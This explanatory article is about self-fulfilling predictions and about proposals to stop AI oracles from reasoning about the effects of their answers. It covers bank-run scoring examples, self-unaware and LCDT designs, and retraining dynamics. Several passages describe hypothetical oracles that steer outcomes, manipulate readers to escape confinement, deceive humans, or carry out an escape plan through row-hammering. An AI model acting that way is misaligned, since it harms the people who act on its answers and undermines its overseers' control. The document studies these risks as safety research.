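# Preventing an AI Model from Reasoning About the Effects of Its Own Outputs

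## What does it mean for a model to reason about the effects of its own answers, and why might it be dangerous?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Because it cannot spend money or run machinery, it looks easier to keep harmless than a system that pursues goals in the world by itself, and it could still be very useful in science or planning. But people act on its answers, so an oracle still changes the world. A capable oracle might also predict those changes, and could then choose an answer for its effects. To prevent this, some researchers have proposed that such a system should not reason about the effects of its own outputs. Others would let the system predict its own influence but remove any reward for using that influence.

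Most of the argument concerns predictors. A predictor is a system, or part of a larger one, that outputs probabilities for statements about the world, such as "this bank will fail before June". Developers can score those probabilities against what later happens and adjust the system to improve its scores. They usually want a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting exactly what it believes. Squared error and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper, and Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers in effect train large language models on the logarithmic score. These rules guarantee that honest reporting is the best strategy only if the forecast does not affect the event.

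### Questions that the answer changes

A question is self-affecting, or "performative" in the technical literature, when its true answer depends on which answer the system gives. Many questions about people are like this, whereas forecasting an eclipse has no effect on the moon. Credit scoring is a familiar example because a bad score helps cause the financial distress that lenders use it to detect. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* discusses an observation by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale that a bad score makes borrowing more expensive and so makes eventual insolvency more likely.

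An answer can also make itself less likely to come true. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* (2025), a reference page on the forum LessWrong, calls such a prophecy "self-refuting", and people often ask for a prediction so that they can prevent what it predicts. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a system that warns drivers of a collision, which works well when the warning prevents the collision. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that anyone who asks an oracle about future risks also wants the answer to help prevent them. Influence is therefore not a fault in itself. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answer, and that the concern is the oracle's discretion over which way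 it influences them.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) measures how strongly people respond to an AI's forecast of their own choices. Participants could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held one dollar. Participants were told that Box B held three dollars if an AI had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. In the first of four studies, which together had 1,305 participants, 41% still took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined the box's contents.

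In the last study, the game ran for five rounds with forecasts that never changed and were not made by an AI. Their accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The rise came from the group whose forecast was always "both boxes", possibly because people who found Box B empty every time had good reason to start taking both. Accuracy rose because people changed their choices, but someone who saw only the accuracy figure could not have distinguished this from better forecasting.

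### The bank

Suppose someone asks an oracle how likely a certain bank is to fail, and the bank's depositors trust the oracle. If it announces a probability below 0.5, they stay calm and the true probability of failure is 0.1. If it announces 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the true probability is 0.98. If it announces nothing, the probability is 0.2. (Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar example, with a newspaper's AI and smoother reactions.)

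The reaction function g gives the true probability g(p) of the event once the oracle has announced p. Here g(p) = 0.1 for every p below 0.5, and g(p) = 0.98 for every p from 0.5 upwards. An answer p is self-consistent, or a fixed point of g, if it is still correct after it is announced, so that g(p) = p. The bank has two such answers, 0.1 and 0.98. The figure of 0.2 is correct only if nobody hears it, because announcing it changes the probability to 0.1.

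If the oracle outputs p and the true probability is then q, the expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². A self-consistent answer has p = q, so its expected squared error is p(1 − p).

| Announced probability | True probability afterwards | Self-consistent? | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | no | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | no | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | yes | 0.0196 |

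The forecast that ruins the bank has less than a quarter of the expected squared error of the one that spares it. The logarithmic score ranks them the same way, with expected losses of about 0.10 and 0.33. The expected squared error, p(1 − p), is largest at 0.5 and falls to zero at either end, so it is small for near-certain events, such as a bank's failure once a run has started. If developers keep whichever version of a system has the best record after its forecasts are published, they will tend to keep the one that starts runs. That version will also look well calibrated, because about ninety-eight of every hundred banks for which it announces a 0.98 probability of failure do fail.

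Steering means choosing an answer for its effects rather than its truth. In the bank's case, either answer is true once the oracle has announced it, so truth cannot settle the choice, and whatever does settle it decides what happens to the bank. Heitzig describes a founder who asks about her startup's chances, for which 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-consistent answers. Her question gives no grounds for choosing among them, but by reporting one, the oracle makes a decision about her world. An oracle that answers in sentences has even more answers to choose from. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* warns that an oracle programmed to give the answer most likely to come true may well find a phrasing that makes the answer come true.

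Steering can also lead the forecaster away from the truth. Suppose readers react by degrees, so that a forecast of p makes the true probability g(p) = 0.15 + 0.5p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.3, and its expected squared error is 0.21. But announcing 0 lowers the true probability to 0.15 and the expected error to 0.15. The forecaster scores better by saying that an event is impossible when it will happen roughly one time in seven. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a best-scoring forecast short of certainty is almost never self-consistent. (The bank is an exception because its g is flat on each side of 0.5.) In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

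### Two dangers

Scoring an oracle only for accuracy can give it a preference for worlds that are easy to predict, as the bank run illustrates. Rubi and Johannes, two researchers writing on the Alignment Forum, argue that because life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which every human is dead. This extreme case assumes an oracle with enormous influence, but the incentive is the same as in the bank run.

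Krueger and colleagues describe the danger in ordinary machine learning. A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting its users better, or by changing who its users are and what they like so that they become easier to predict. The researchers built a small test to see which of these a learner does. The learner has to guess two random quantities, both centred on zero, so its best guess for each is zero if it does not influence them. But if its guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to guess. Standard training, which corrects the learner for its error on the present step, did not lead it to exploit this. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In some settings the exploit became common, although the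 measure of performance had not changed.

The other danger is that a model uses its answers to pursue a goal other than accuracy, and gives accurate answers to advance or hide that goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, observe that even when engineers have sealed off every other channel, "the AI can affect the world through its answers". In their deliberately pessimistic model, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle receives the highest possible reward for escaping its confinement, and at least one of its possible outputs would eventually bring about its release through its effect on the people who read it. The oracle therefore chooses such an output. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that nobody knows how easily answers can manipulate people. They assume the worst because a design that is safe in the hardest case should be safe in easier ones.

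If no developer gave the system such a goal, it would have to come from training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Later training on human ratings rewards answers for their effect on the raters.

The two dangers need different remedies. Developers could remove the direct incentive to make the world predictable by scoring only forecasts that nobody had read, but this would not remove a goal the model had acquired elsewhere. Self-consistent answers can also conceal such a goal. An oracle that favoured bank failures could announce a 0.98 probability of failure every time and remain calibrated, because the announcement itself would make failure that likely.

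### The case for forbidding the reasoning

Both dangers seem to require the same three steps. The system has to represent, in some form, that its output will reach readers, predict what those readers will do on seeing each candidate answer, and choose an answer by comparing the results. The first two steps are self-referential reasoning, in which a system models how its own answer will change the world, and without them it has nothing to compare. A ban on this reasoning is attractive because a system that can't trace the effects of its answers can't aim for them, so nobody has to discover what goals the system has or write down the right ones.

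Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it chooses its prediction without considering the prediction's effects. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as constant, which leaves only one valid prediction. They contrast it with an oracle that picks whichever self-consistent answer is best for humanity. That oracle would need to know what is best for humanity, and people turned to oracles largely to avoid solving that problem. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise write that such systems would ideally not think about influencing the world at all.

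A model may not need to reason about the effects of its answers to cause this harm. The learner that Krueger and colleagues tested consisted of two adjustable numbers and had no model of anything. The outer loop steered it by keeping whatever had worked. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell argues that a predictor's forecasts can be self-fulfilling even if the predictor isn't aware of itself.

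Bengio and colleagues raise a different objection, that the reasoning is not sufficient for the harm. They distinguish forecasting the consequences of an action from choosing a forecast in order to bring consequences about. In their view, a predictor may forecast the consequences of even its own published answers, provided that nothing in training rewards it for choosing answers for their effects. The bank's probable failure if the oracle announces 0.98 is then another fact about the world, which ordinary code around the predictor could use to withhold the announcement. The disagreement is over whether a system that can predict its own influence will end up using it.

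### Where the idea came from

Social scientists and philosophers argued about self-affecting predictions long before anyone worried about AI. Heitzig traces the debate from Oskar Morgenstern in 1928, through Robert Merton's work on the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, to Karl Popper in 1957. They debated whether a public prediction of a social event could be correct. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public prediction exists under certain conditions.

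In AI safety, this worry developed alongside the idea of an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined oracles as one approach to the dangers of superintelligent systems and found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rourke formally modeled the worry about an oracle's answers. Abram Demski published "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" on LessWrong in October 2019, and Maxwell's essay grew out of the discussion that followed.

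In the same year, Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, described the broadest version of what the restriction hoped to achieve, a question-answering system that does no reasoning about the consequences of its output. One design Byrnes considered, the self-unaware system, would have a model of the world in which nothing is marked as the system itself. Byrnes also allowed a fallback, in which a system that incidentally came to model the consequences of its output would at least do nothing with that knowledge. A system could meet this fallback while failing the original demand.

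## Can the restriction be stated coherently?

The requirement that an oracle not reason about the effects of its outputs can mean at least four different things, and a system can satisfy one while violating another.

- A ban on self-knowledge: the system's model of the world contains no entry marked as the system itself or as its own output. It may contain any other fact, including facts about AI systems.
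- A ban on inference: the system may represent itself, but it never works out what would follow from giving a particular answer.
- A ban on use: the system may work out what would follow from each answer, but these results play no part in which answer it gives.
- A ban on reward: nothing in training rewards or selects the system for what happens after its answers go out. The ban leaves open what the trained system knows or infers.

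The ban on self-knowledge concerns what a model contains, the bans on inference and use concern what it computes, and the ban on reward concerns how it was trained. The ban on inference implies the ban on use, since a system can't use a result it never derives. Supporters of the ban on self-knowledge hope that it implies both, because a system that doesn't represent its own output has nothing to draw the inference from. The ban on reward is independent of the other three. A model could acquire a habit of steering by accident during training, without being rewarded for it. A process outside a model can also select it for its effects even though the model contains no information about itself, as happened to the simple learner that Krueger and colleagues tested.

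### The self-unaware design

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a 2019 post that Byrnes labelled preliminary brainstorming, states the ban on self-knowledge most fully. The proposed system learns to predict hidden parts of a large dataset, such as the whole internet, from the rest. Its model of the world has no special entry for the system, its parts or its consequences. The model may still contain facts that happen to be about the system. If the system runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from the news that an AI project is using that supercomputer. But it doesn't conclude that the project is "me", because its model has no "me" to match the project with.

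Such a system doesn't represent itself as having inputs or outputs, so people can't question it in the usual way. Byrnes proposed using ordinary code to query its world model. To look for a cancer cure, the code would search for the most probable scenario in which someone discovers one in the next ten years. The output might describe a university scientist who combines two known therapies, and people could then try that combination. Byrnes thought manipulation and self-preservation were "completely out of the question". A scenario might leave out something important, such as that the "cure" ends cancer by killing everyone. Byrnes wasn't very worried, because people could check how probable the scenario was and ask follow-up questions about the treatment.

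The design gets more complicated once the oracle is famous. Suppose its data include news stories about the cancer cure, and someone asks for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The most likely scenario may be that scientists in Mexico get the cure from their self-unaware oracle, so the system has to predict what that oracle would tell them. If it wrongly predicts that the oracle in Mexico would manipulate the scientists, it will print manipulative text, even though it has no aim of its own. Byrnes thought this error was far too specific to be likely. As a precaution, the code could specify a cure found by a group with no access to any AI oracle.

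Byrnes later withdrew two claims about which systems would qualify. One was that any system qualifies if it takes an input, runs a deterministic computation and prints the result, because a computable function has the same value wherever anyone computes it. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that a conventional reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, can be a deterministic program too. Shah added that the argument would also prove that humans are not deterministic systems. Byrnes marked the claim as wrong.

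The other withdrawn claim concerned Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Byrnes had written that a computer running it would never arrive at the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff Induction". According to the correction, the method selects a predictive program, and the claim depends on whether that program has a concept of itself, which is much less obvious. Similarly, the procedure that trains a neural network is a few lines of arithmetic with no concept of anything, but little follows from this about the network it produces.

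Shah's main objection still stands. Shah accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but thought that nobody knows how to build one or could tell in advance whether a given system would be one. Byrnes's other two examples were a distant successor to the language model GPT-2 and an algorithm resembling the human neocortex. Shah expected both to form models of themselves, because knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it. The objection also counts against Byrnes's definition of self-unawareness as the absence of a "specially-flagged" entry. An engineer could look for the flag in a database, but nobody has specified what would count as one in a trained network.

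Another commenter offered evolution as a counterexample, since it has no concept of itself but still behaves in some ways as if it were preserving itself. Byrnes replied by distinguishing bacteria, whose lineages stumble on something useful and repeat it, from people, who can foresee an action's result and so choose a useful one from the start. He conceded that blind repetition can happen in any system, self-aware or not, and held that only foresight is unusually dangerous, which is a weaker claim than the original.

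### Does "the AI in that building" lack anything?

Byrnes supported the design by analogy with David Hume's view that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". In the same way, Byrnes wrote, "you can't derive a first-person perspective from any amount of third-person information". Some well-known cases in philosophy support this.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. Perry was that shopper. He had correctly believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he only stopped and checked his own cart when he came to believe "I am making a mess". If he had seen himself in a mirror without recognizing himself, he could have truthfully said "he is making a mess" and continued the chase. Perry concludes that we must distinguish what someone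 believes from the state they are in when they believe it. Anyone can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess, but only someone who would express their belief as "I am making a mess" would check their own cart.

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis argues that neither would necessarily know which god he is. What they lack can't be a fact about the world, since they already know all of those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* notes that examples like Perry's have convinced many philosophers that beliefs about who and where one is form a distinct category.

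Byrnes's oracle would have to be like the two gods. Lewis also discusses Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, whose ignorance is easier to overcome. Lingens can read his own biography and a detailed description of the library without discovering who or where he is. But if the books also convince him that the only person with the view he sees around him is Rudolf Lingens, in aisle five on the sixth floor, he can work out both. Reading is enough because he can combine it with the little first-person knowledge he already has. Byrnes's claim applies only to a system that begins with no first-person knowledge, so it can be true and still give little protection. A predictor that treats some text as its present input may already have something like Lingens's view of the shelves, and it could learn the rest from news stories about an oracle in Mexico.

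Suppose the system can describe "the AI in that building" completely but never identify it as itself. Whether it could still steer depends partly on a dispute about human action. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that action requires any first-person thought. In their example, François believes that François is about to be shot and that François will not be shot if he ducks under the table, and he wants François not to be shot. They think these beliefs and this desire can fully explain why he ducks. They suggest that people might form intentions about everybody, with an intention taking effect only when it matches an action the person can perform. They also imagine a chief executive too distracted to know where he is or where his beer is. His assistants monitor his brain and bring him a beer when he wants one.

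The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* (2024) sets out the replies. Dilip Ninan supposes that François and a bystander, Anais, have exactly the same third-person beliefs and desires, but François ducks and Anais runs for help. Both can duck, so the obvious explanation for their different actions is that only François believes "I am François". Stephan Torre adds that Anais would not use a magical power to make François duck if she did not know she had it. Ruth Millikan takes a middle position. She thinks people do have a special name for themselves, but it is special because they know how to move the person it names, and it need not work like the word "I". Perry still holds, in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), that some words like "I" are essential in the sense he intended.

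Lacking a first-person view is a real gap in knowledge, but it doesn't reliably separate dangerous systems from safe ones. People may well need I-thoughts, because they have many possible actions and have to connect a plan with their own limbs. An oracle has one output, and its engineers have already made the connection. Suppose a search inside the system ranks statements of the form "the AI in that building announces p" by how desirable their results are, and the surrounding code publishes the top-ranked p. The system then steers without needing anything that stands for "I", with the code in the role of the chief executive's assistants. The Alzheimer's example is already close to this, because the system prints whatever it predicts the oracle in Mexico would print. Conversely, a system that identified itself perfectly but never ranked answers by their results would not steer.

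### Cutting the link to the reader

In the discussion of the 2019 post, Byrnes observed that a system needs two kinds of knowledge to learn how its decisions affect the world. It has to know about its own operations, for example that it wrote a 0 into a certain register, and about what they cause, for example that programmers read the register and change what they do. The self-unaware design withholds the first kind of knowledge, whereas a ban on inference blocks the step from operations to consequences.

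Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger gave this ban a precise form in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). Under causal decision theory, an agent uses a diagram of causes and effects to find the action with the best expected consequences. Their "lonely" variant, LCDT, does the same after cutting the last link in every path from the agent's decision to any other decision, including the agent's own later ones. Everyone else's behaviour is then fixed at an average over what the agent might have been expected to do. The cuts apply only when the agent decides, so it can keep an accurate model of how it influences people, but it can't use that part of the model to choose its action.

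The restriction is meant to rule out deception, which works by changing what somebody else decides. In one of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems, an agent earns reward for matching a human's choices over many rounds. If it fails every round before the last, the human will copy it in the last round, where the reward is large enough to make up for the failures. An agent using ordinary causal decision theory therefore fails on purpose, but an LCDT agent tries to match the human every time because it doesn't expect its failures to affect the human.

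An LCDT agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it", because it expects the request to change nothing. Shimi and Hubinger accept this limitation and suggest using such agents mainly to simulate people or other systems.

The problem is worse for an oracle. In the bank example, the true probability of failure is 0.1 after an announcement below 0.5 and 0.98 after any other. An LCDT oracle that wants a low squared error treats the depositors' behaviour as already determined by what it initially expected to announce. If it starts out thinking that a figure below 0.5 is as likely as a higher one, it calculates a failure probability of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.54. It announces 0.54 and starts a run. If it starts out 90% sure of announcing a low figure, it calculates and announces 0.188, and the bank is probably safe. Both forecasts are wrong once depositors have heard them, and whether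 the bank is likely to fail depends on the oracle's initial guess about its own announcement. Shimi and Hubinger say it isn't clear how to compute that guess, though the guess makes no difference in their own test problems.

The ban also misses some of what it is meant to block. LCDT works only if the agent's model labels the other agents correctly. Shimi and Hubinger point out that if the model represents a person as a collection of small mechanisms, none of which is an agent by itself, LCDT has no causal link to cut and does not stop the agent from deceiving that person. The agent won't ask someone nearby to open the door, but it might exploit that person's nervous system.

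### Within-universe processing

By 2021 Byrnes had decided that "self-awareness" was the wrong term to base the proposal on. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* replaces it with a distinction between two kinds of consequences of a step in a computation. "Within-universe" consequences happen entirely inside the intended algorithm. They would be the same if the program ran in encrypted form in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. "4th-wall-breaking" consequences pass through the outside world, as when a depositor reads a forecast and withdraws her savings. A system does only within-universe processing if none of its operations is more likely to happen because of anticipated 4th-wall-breaking consequences.

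This extends the ban on use from the final answer to every step that leads to it, and permits far more self-knowledge than the 2019 design did. Byrnes imagines adding a predictor's own internal activity at one moment to the things it has to predict at the next. The predictor might learn a fair amount about itself, but it would still be doing within-universe processing as long as it tried only to predict that activity and didn't adjust it to make the next prediction easier. In reply to a commenter, Byrnes compared side effects in general to the butterfly whose wings eventually cause a tornado in Kansas, since the tornado doesn't help explain why the butterfly flapped.

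In this definition, anticipation doesn't have to be an explicit prediction. A robot that repeats a movement because the movement earned a reward last time counts as 4th-wall-breaking. An identical robot in a simulation doesn't, because its whole world is inside the program. Krueger and colleagues' learner is harder to classify, because it was selected for its effects but anticipated nothing.

Byrnes had hoped to show that processing concerned only with a computation's own contents could never turn into processing that tries to affect the outside world, but concluded that the barrier isn't perfect. Some people take seriously the idea that they live in a computer simulation, and a few of them may try to influence whoever is running it. If they are right, their simulation is a computation that has made this change. Byrnes guessed that the change would be a bigger leap for a predictor, since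 nothing in its training gives it a reason to consider what its processing does outside the algorithm, but admitted that the argument wasn't rigorous.

A stranger difficulty is that a good predictor of people has to model what they think, and one of those people might suspect that she is being simulated and look for a way out. If the predictor follows her reasoning in enough detail, its own computation could carry out her plan, for instance by "row-hammering", which means accessing one part of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring parts flip. The predictor would have no goal of its own, but some of its operations would happen because of their expected effects outside the predictor. Byrnes found this logic "pretty sound" and hoped that a larger system built around the predictor would learn not to run such simulations step by step.

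Byrnes had argued that training gives a predictor no incentive for 4th-wall-breaking processing. Hubinger objected in the comments that training could still produce a deceptive model, because a deceptive model might be the simplest one that performs well. Byrnes replied that a model with no ability to plan in the real world should be simpler still and should predict just as accurately. That depends on whether planning is a separate component that adds to a model's complexity or comes with abilities a good predictor needs anyway, such as building models and searching over strategies. Hubinger thought planning comes with those abilities, and Byrnes doubted it, though without much confidence. Neither had an experiment to settle the question.

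The definition is coherent, but it requires explaining why each operation happens, and an operation can have several true explanations. Byrnes imagines a number in a network that has the value 1.2345 because the best-scoring network has that value there, and also because the value helps to exploit a fault in the chip. One would test whether the fault matters by asking whether the number would have been the same if chips had no such fault. The equivalent test for an oracle would be to change how its readers react, keep everything else the same, and see whether its answer changes. The result is hard to interpret for a self-affecting question, because the readers' reactions are part of what makes the answer true, so an honest oracle's answer should change too.

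### Four test cases

The ban on reward avoids these puzzles because it places no requirements on the finished model. Researchers at LawZero propose a version they call consequence invariance, under which no training signal carries information about what the model's predictions led to. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states that a good estimator must be able to understand the consequences of its own estimates. Developers can at least check whether they have obeyed this ban, since it concerns their own procedure. Hubinger's point about simplicity still applies, though, because he argues that steering could appear without being rewarded.

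Applying the four bans to the same four requests shows how they differ. In the first, a newspaper will publish the oracle's forecast of whether a bank will fail. In the second, someone asks the oracle whether an identical copy, which is receiving the same question, will answer yes. In the third, an economist asks how AI forecasts affect bank share prices. In the fourth, a port authority asks to be told about likely collisions in time to prevent them.

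| Request | Ban on self-knowledge | Ban on inference | Ban on use | Ban on reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published forecast | Allowed, but the oracle can't identify the forecast as its own | Allowed, but the oracle must ignore how depositors will react to it | Unclear whether the oracle may use their reaction to find a correct answer | Allowed |
| Identical copy | The oracle may describe the copy, but can't conclude "it will answer as I do" | Does not apply | Does not apply | Allowed |
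| AI forecasts and markets | Allowed | Depends on whether the ban covers other systems' forecasts | Allowed | Allowed |
| Warning | The oracle may estimate the risk, but not as something it will tell anyone | The oracle can't work out that its warning would help | The oracle can't warn because warning would help | Allowed, but developers can't train on collisions avoided |

The published forecast shows that the ban on use is ambiguous. On a strict reading, the oracle may not consider an answer's effects when choosing it. It then can't look for a self-consistent answer, because that requires knowing how depositors would react to each figure. It could report 0.2, but that figure is right only if nobody hears it. On a looser reading, the oracle may use the depositors' reactions to work out which answers would be true, but not to prefer one true answer to another. This reading is coherent and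 closer to what people fear about steering, but it leaves the oracle with two true answers, 0.1 and 0.98, and no permitted way to choose between them. Any rule for choosing, even "give the lower figure", has to come from outside the ban.

The identical copy shows that the same problem can arise without any effects. If both copies are deterministic and receive the same question, they will give the same answer, and either yes or no will be correct if both say it. Neither copy influences the other, so a ban on inferring or using the effects of an answer does not apply. A ban on rewarding effects also does not stop developers from training the two copies to settle on whichever answer makes them easier to predict.

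Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, show how far this kind of reasoning can go. They study idealized agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and so treat themselves as part of the world. If such an agent favours simple hypotheses in the way Solomonoff induction does, its beliefs about its own behaviour are always linked to its beliefs about its surroundings, because a world that contains similar agents takes less information to describe. When two identical agents of this kind play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, each can treat its own choice as evidence of the other's and cooperate. A ban worded in terms of causes and effects would miss this. A ban on treating one's own output as evidence about anything would catch it, but would also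 prevent a model from learning that similar systems make similar mistakes. (Byrnes's oracle differs from these agents in that it would predict its own outputs only if they turned up in its data.)

The economist's question is harmless, so any version of the restriction that forbids it is too broad. But a correct answer includes the general fact that depositors rush to withdraw their money when a trusted AI announces a high probability of failure. Anyone who knows this can work out what "the AI in that building" would cause by announcing a probability of 0.6. If the ban on inference allows the general fact and forbids only applying it to the oracle's own answers, the oracle has to know which answers are its own to obey. The ban on self-knowledge denies it that knowledge, so the oracle can't apply the ban on inference itself. Somebody else would have to build the exception into the system, as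 Shimi and Hubinger do by cutting links in a diagram.

The port authority wants a warning because it will influence the ships. But an oracle that raises the alarm because the ships will then turn is choosing its answer for its effects, so the ban on use rules out good warnings as well as manipulative ones. The authority can instead ask how likely a collision is if a warning goes out and how likely it is if none does. The oracle can answer both questions accurately without breaking the ban on use or the ban on reward. Port officials, or a rule they have written in ordinary code, can then decide, instead of the oracle, whether the warning's effects justify sending it.

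## Would a model that knows nothing of itself stop making self-fulfilling predictions?

If engineers built the self-unaware oracle that Byrnes described, and it stayed unaware of itself as it learned, it couldn't compare its possible answers by their effects, because it wouldn't know that it gives answers. (Whether a capable model would stay unaware is a separate problem.) Maxwell's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes three ways such a system could still make self-fulfilling predictions.

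### Belief in a predictor that is always right

The oracle may have information about a machine whose predictions always seem to come true. The machine could be another company's oracle or the oracle itself, described from outside. Suppose people will soon ask that machine whether the bank will fail. To forecast the bank, the oracle has to forecast the machine's announcement. If it predicts an announcement of 0.2, it calculates that depositors will stay calm and that the true probability will be 0.1. That would make the machine wrong, so the oracle changes its predicted announcement to 0.1. The announcement now matches the result, so the oracle stops revising. It has found a self-consistent answer even though it treats the machine as someone else's.

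Whether an oracle would reason in this circle depends on how it searches. In the comments, Byrnes asked Maxwell to explain the argument using two identical machines, each of which has full information about the other and none about itself. Maxwell supposed that machine A forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising it to make it more plausible. An important person is about to consult machine B, which has an excellent forecasting record, so a story in which B gives no forecast or a wrong one is implausible. A changes B's forecast to fit the later events, but the person acts on that forecast, so A has to change the later events too. A repeats these revisions until the forecast and the events fit each other.

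Maxwell conceded that this might not always happen. A revision that repairs one fault can create another, so a search that accepts only improvements may get stuck at an inconsistent story. But a self-consistent story has neither fault and is among the most plausible stories available, so a good search will tend to end at one. Simulated annealing, for example, sometimes accepts a worse draft, which can lead to a better one. Beam search keeps many drafts at once. If a million drafts each give B a different forecast, the search discards those in which the forecast fails, leaving only drafts with self-fulfilling forecasts.

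This kind of search can also bring back the preference for predictable outcomes. In the bank example, two consistent stories remain. In one, B announces a 0.1 probability of failure and the bank stays open, which has probability 0.9 given that announcement. In the other, B announces a 0.98 probability of failure and the bank fails, which has probability 0.98 given that announcement. If both announcements seem equally likely beforehand, an oracle that searches for the single most probable story will choose the one in which the bank fails.

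Byrnes had described the underlying mistake in *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* (2019). Suppose a system expects a gloomy forecast and expects the bank to survive, then learns that the forecast would cause a run. It should raise its probability that the bank will fail. If it instead lowers its probability of the gloomy forecast, it is choosing the forecast partly for its consequences. One commenter replied that a model can avoid part of the problem by sampling from its probabilities instead of searching for the most likely complete text. Another doubted that a model trained only to predict the next word would gain anything by looking ahead. Byrnes answered that predicting the next word well requires a guess about the longer passage it belongs to. Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he treated the mistake as one reasoning error among many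 and expected further training to correct it.

Byrnes also asked whether it would help to ask only questions that don't involve any other highly accurate predictor, for instance by asking about a world without such predictors. Maxwell replied, "Could work."

### Nested simulations and repeated questions

On Maxwell's second route, the oracle predicts a machine like itself by simulating it in detail. The simulated machine simulates another, and so on. If the oracle runs out of computing power, it crashes and gives no answer. But if it underestimates its own computing power, it may give the simulated machines less than it really has, and one near the bottom of the chain may crash first. The machine directly above it then predicts a world in which no forecast appears. The next machine up predicts a world in which that prediction has been announced, and each further level adds another round of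 announcement and reaction.

The third route requires only ordinary use. People ask a question, and the oracle's answer becomes part of its data, like any other event. When they ask again, the oracle accounts for how people will respond to the earlier answer and gives a different one. They keep asking until the answer stops changing. Two oracles without self-knowledge could produce the same effect if each received the other's forecasts.

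Both routes apply the reaction function g repeatedly, so each new forecast is the probability the event would have if people reacted to the previous forecast. The result depends on how people react and sometimes on the first forecast.

| How people react | First forecast | Later forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mildly, with g(p) = 0.15 + 0.5p | 0 | 0.15, 0.225, 0.2625, and so on towards 0.3 |
| Like the bank's depositors | 0.2 | 0.1 every time |
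| Like the bank's depositors | 0.6 | 0.98 every time |
| By preventing the event if its forecast probability is above 0.5, and otherwise letting it happen | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0, without end |

The last row is a counterexample to Maxwell's claim that every level of simulation comes one step closer to a self-consistent answer. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use this case to show that a self-consistent answer does not always exist. A nested simulation of it would give 0 or 1 depending on whether it had an odd or even number of levels. Real reactions can have similar jumps. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin that the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

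### Where retraining leads

Machine learning developers routinely do something close to the third route. They release a model, collect new data that the model has influenced, and train it again. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives conditions under which this process settles at a stable model, one that retraining on its own data would leave unchanged. For a single probability scored by squared error, the process settles if changing the forecast always changes the true probability by a smaller amount. The mild reaction in the table meets this condition. The bank doesn't, because its depositors react abruptly at 0.5, but retraining still settles at one of its two self-consistent answers.

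Farina and Perdomo prove a more general result that holds however people react. If a learner is "no-regret", meaning that its average error eventually becomes no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, then choosing at random among all the models it has released gives an approximately stable mixture. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, a learner that announces the average of all past outcomes settles near 0.5, and the event happens about half the time. Its forecasts match the long-run frequency even though each forecast determined whether the event happened. Stability also doesn't mean that the learner has found the forecasts with the lowest error.

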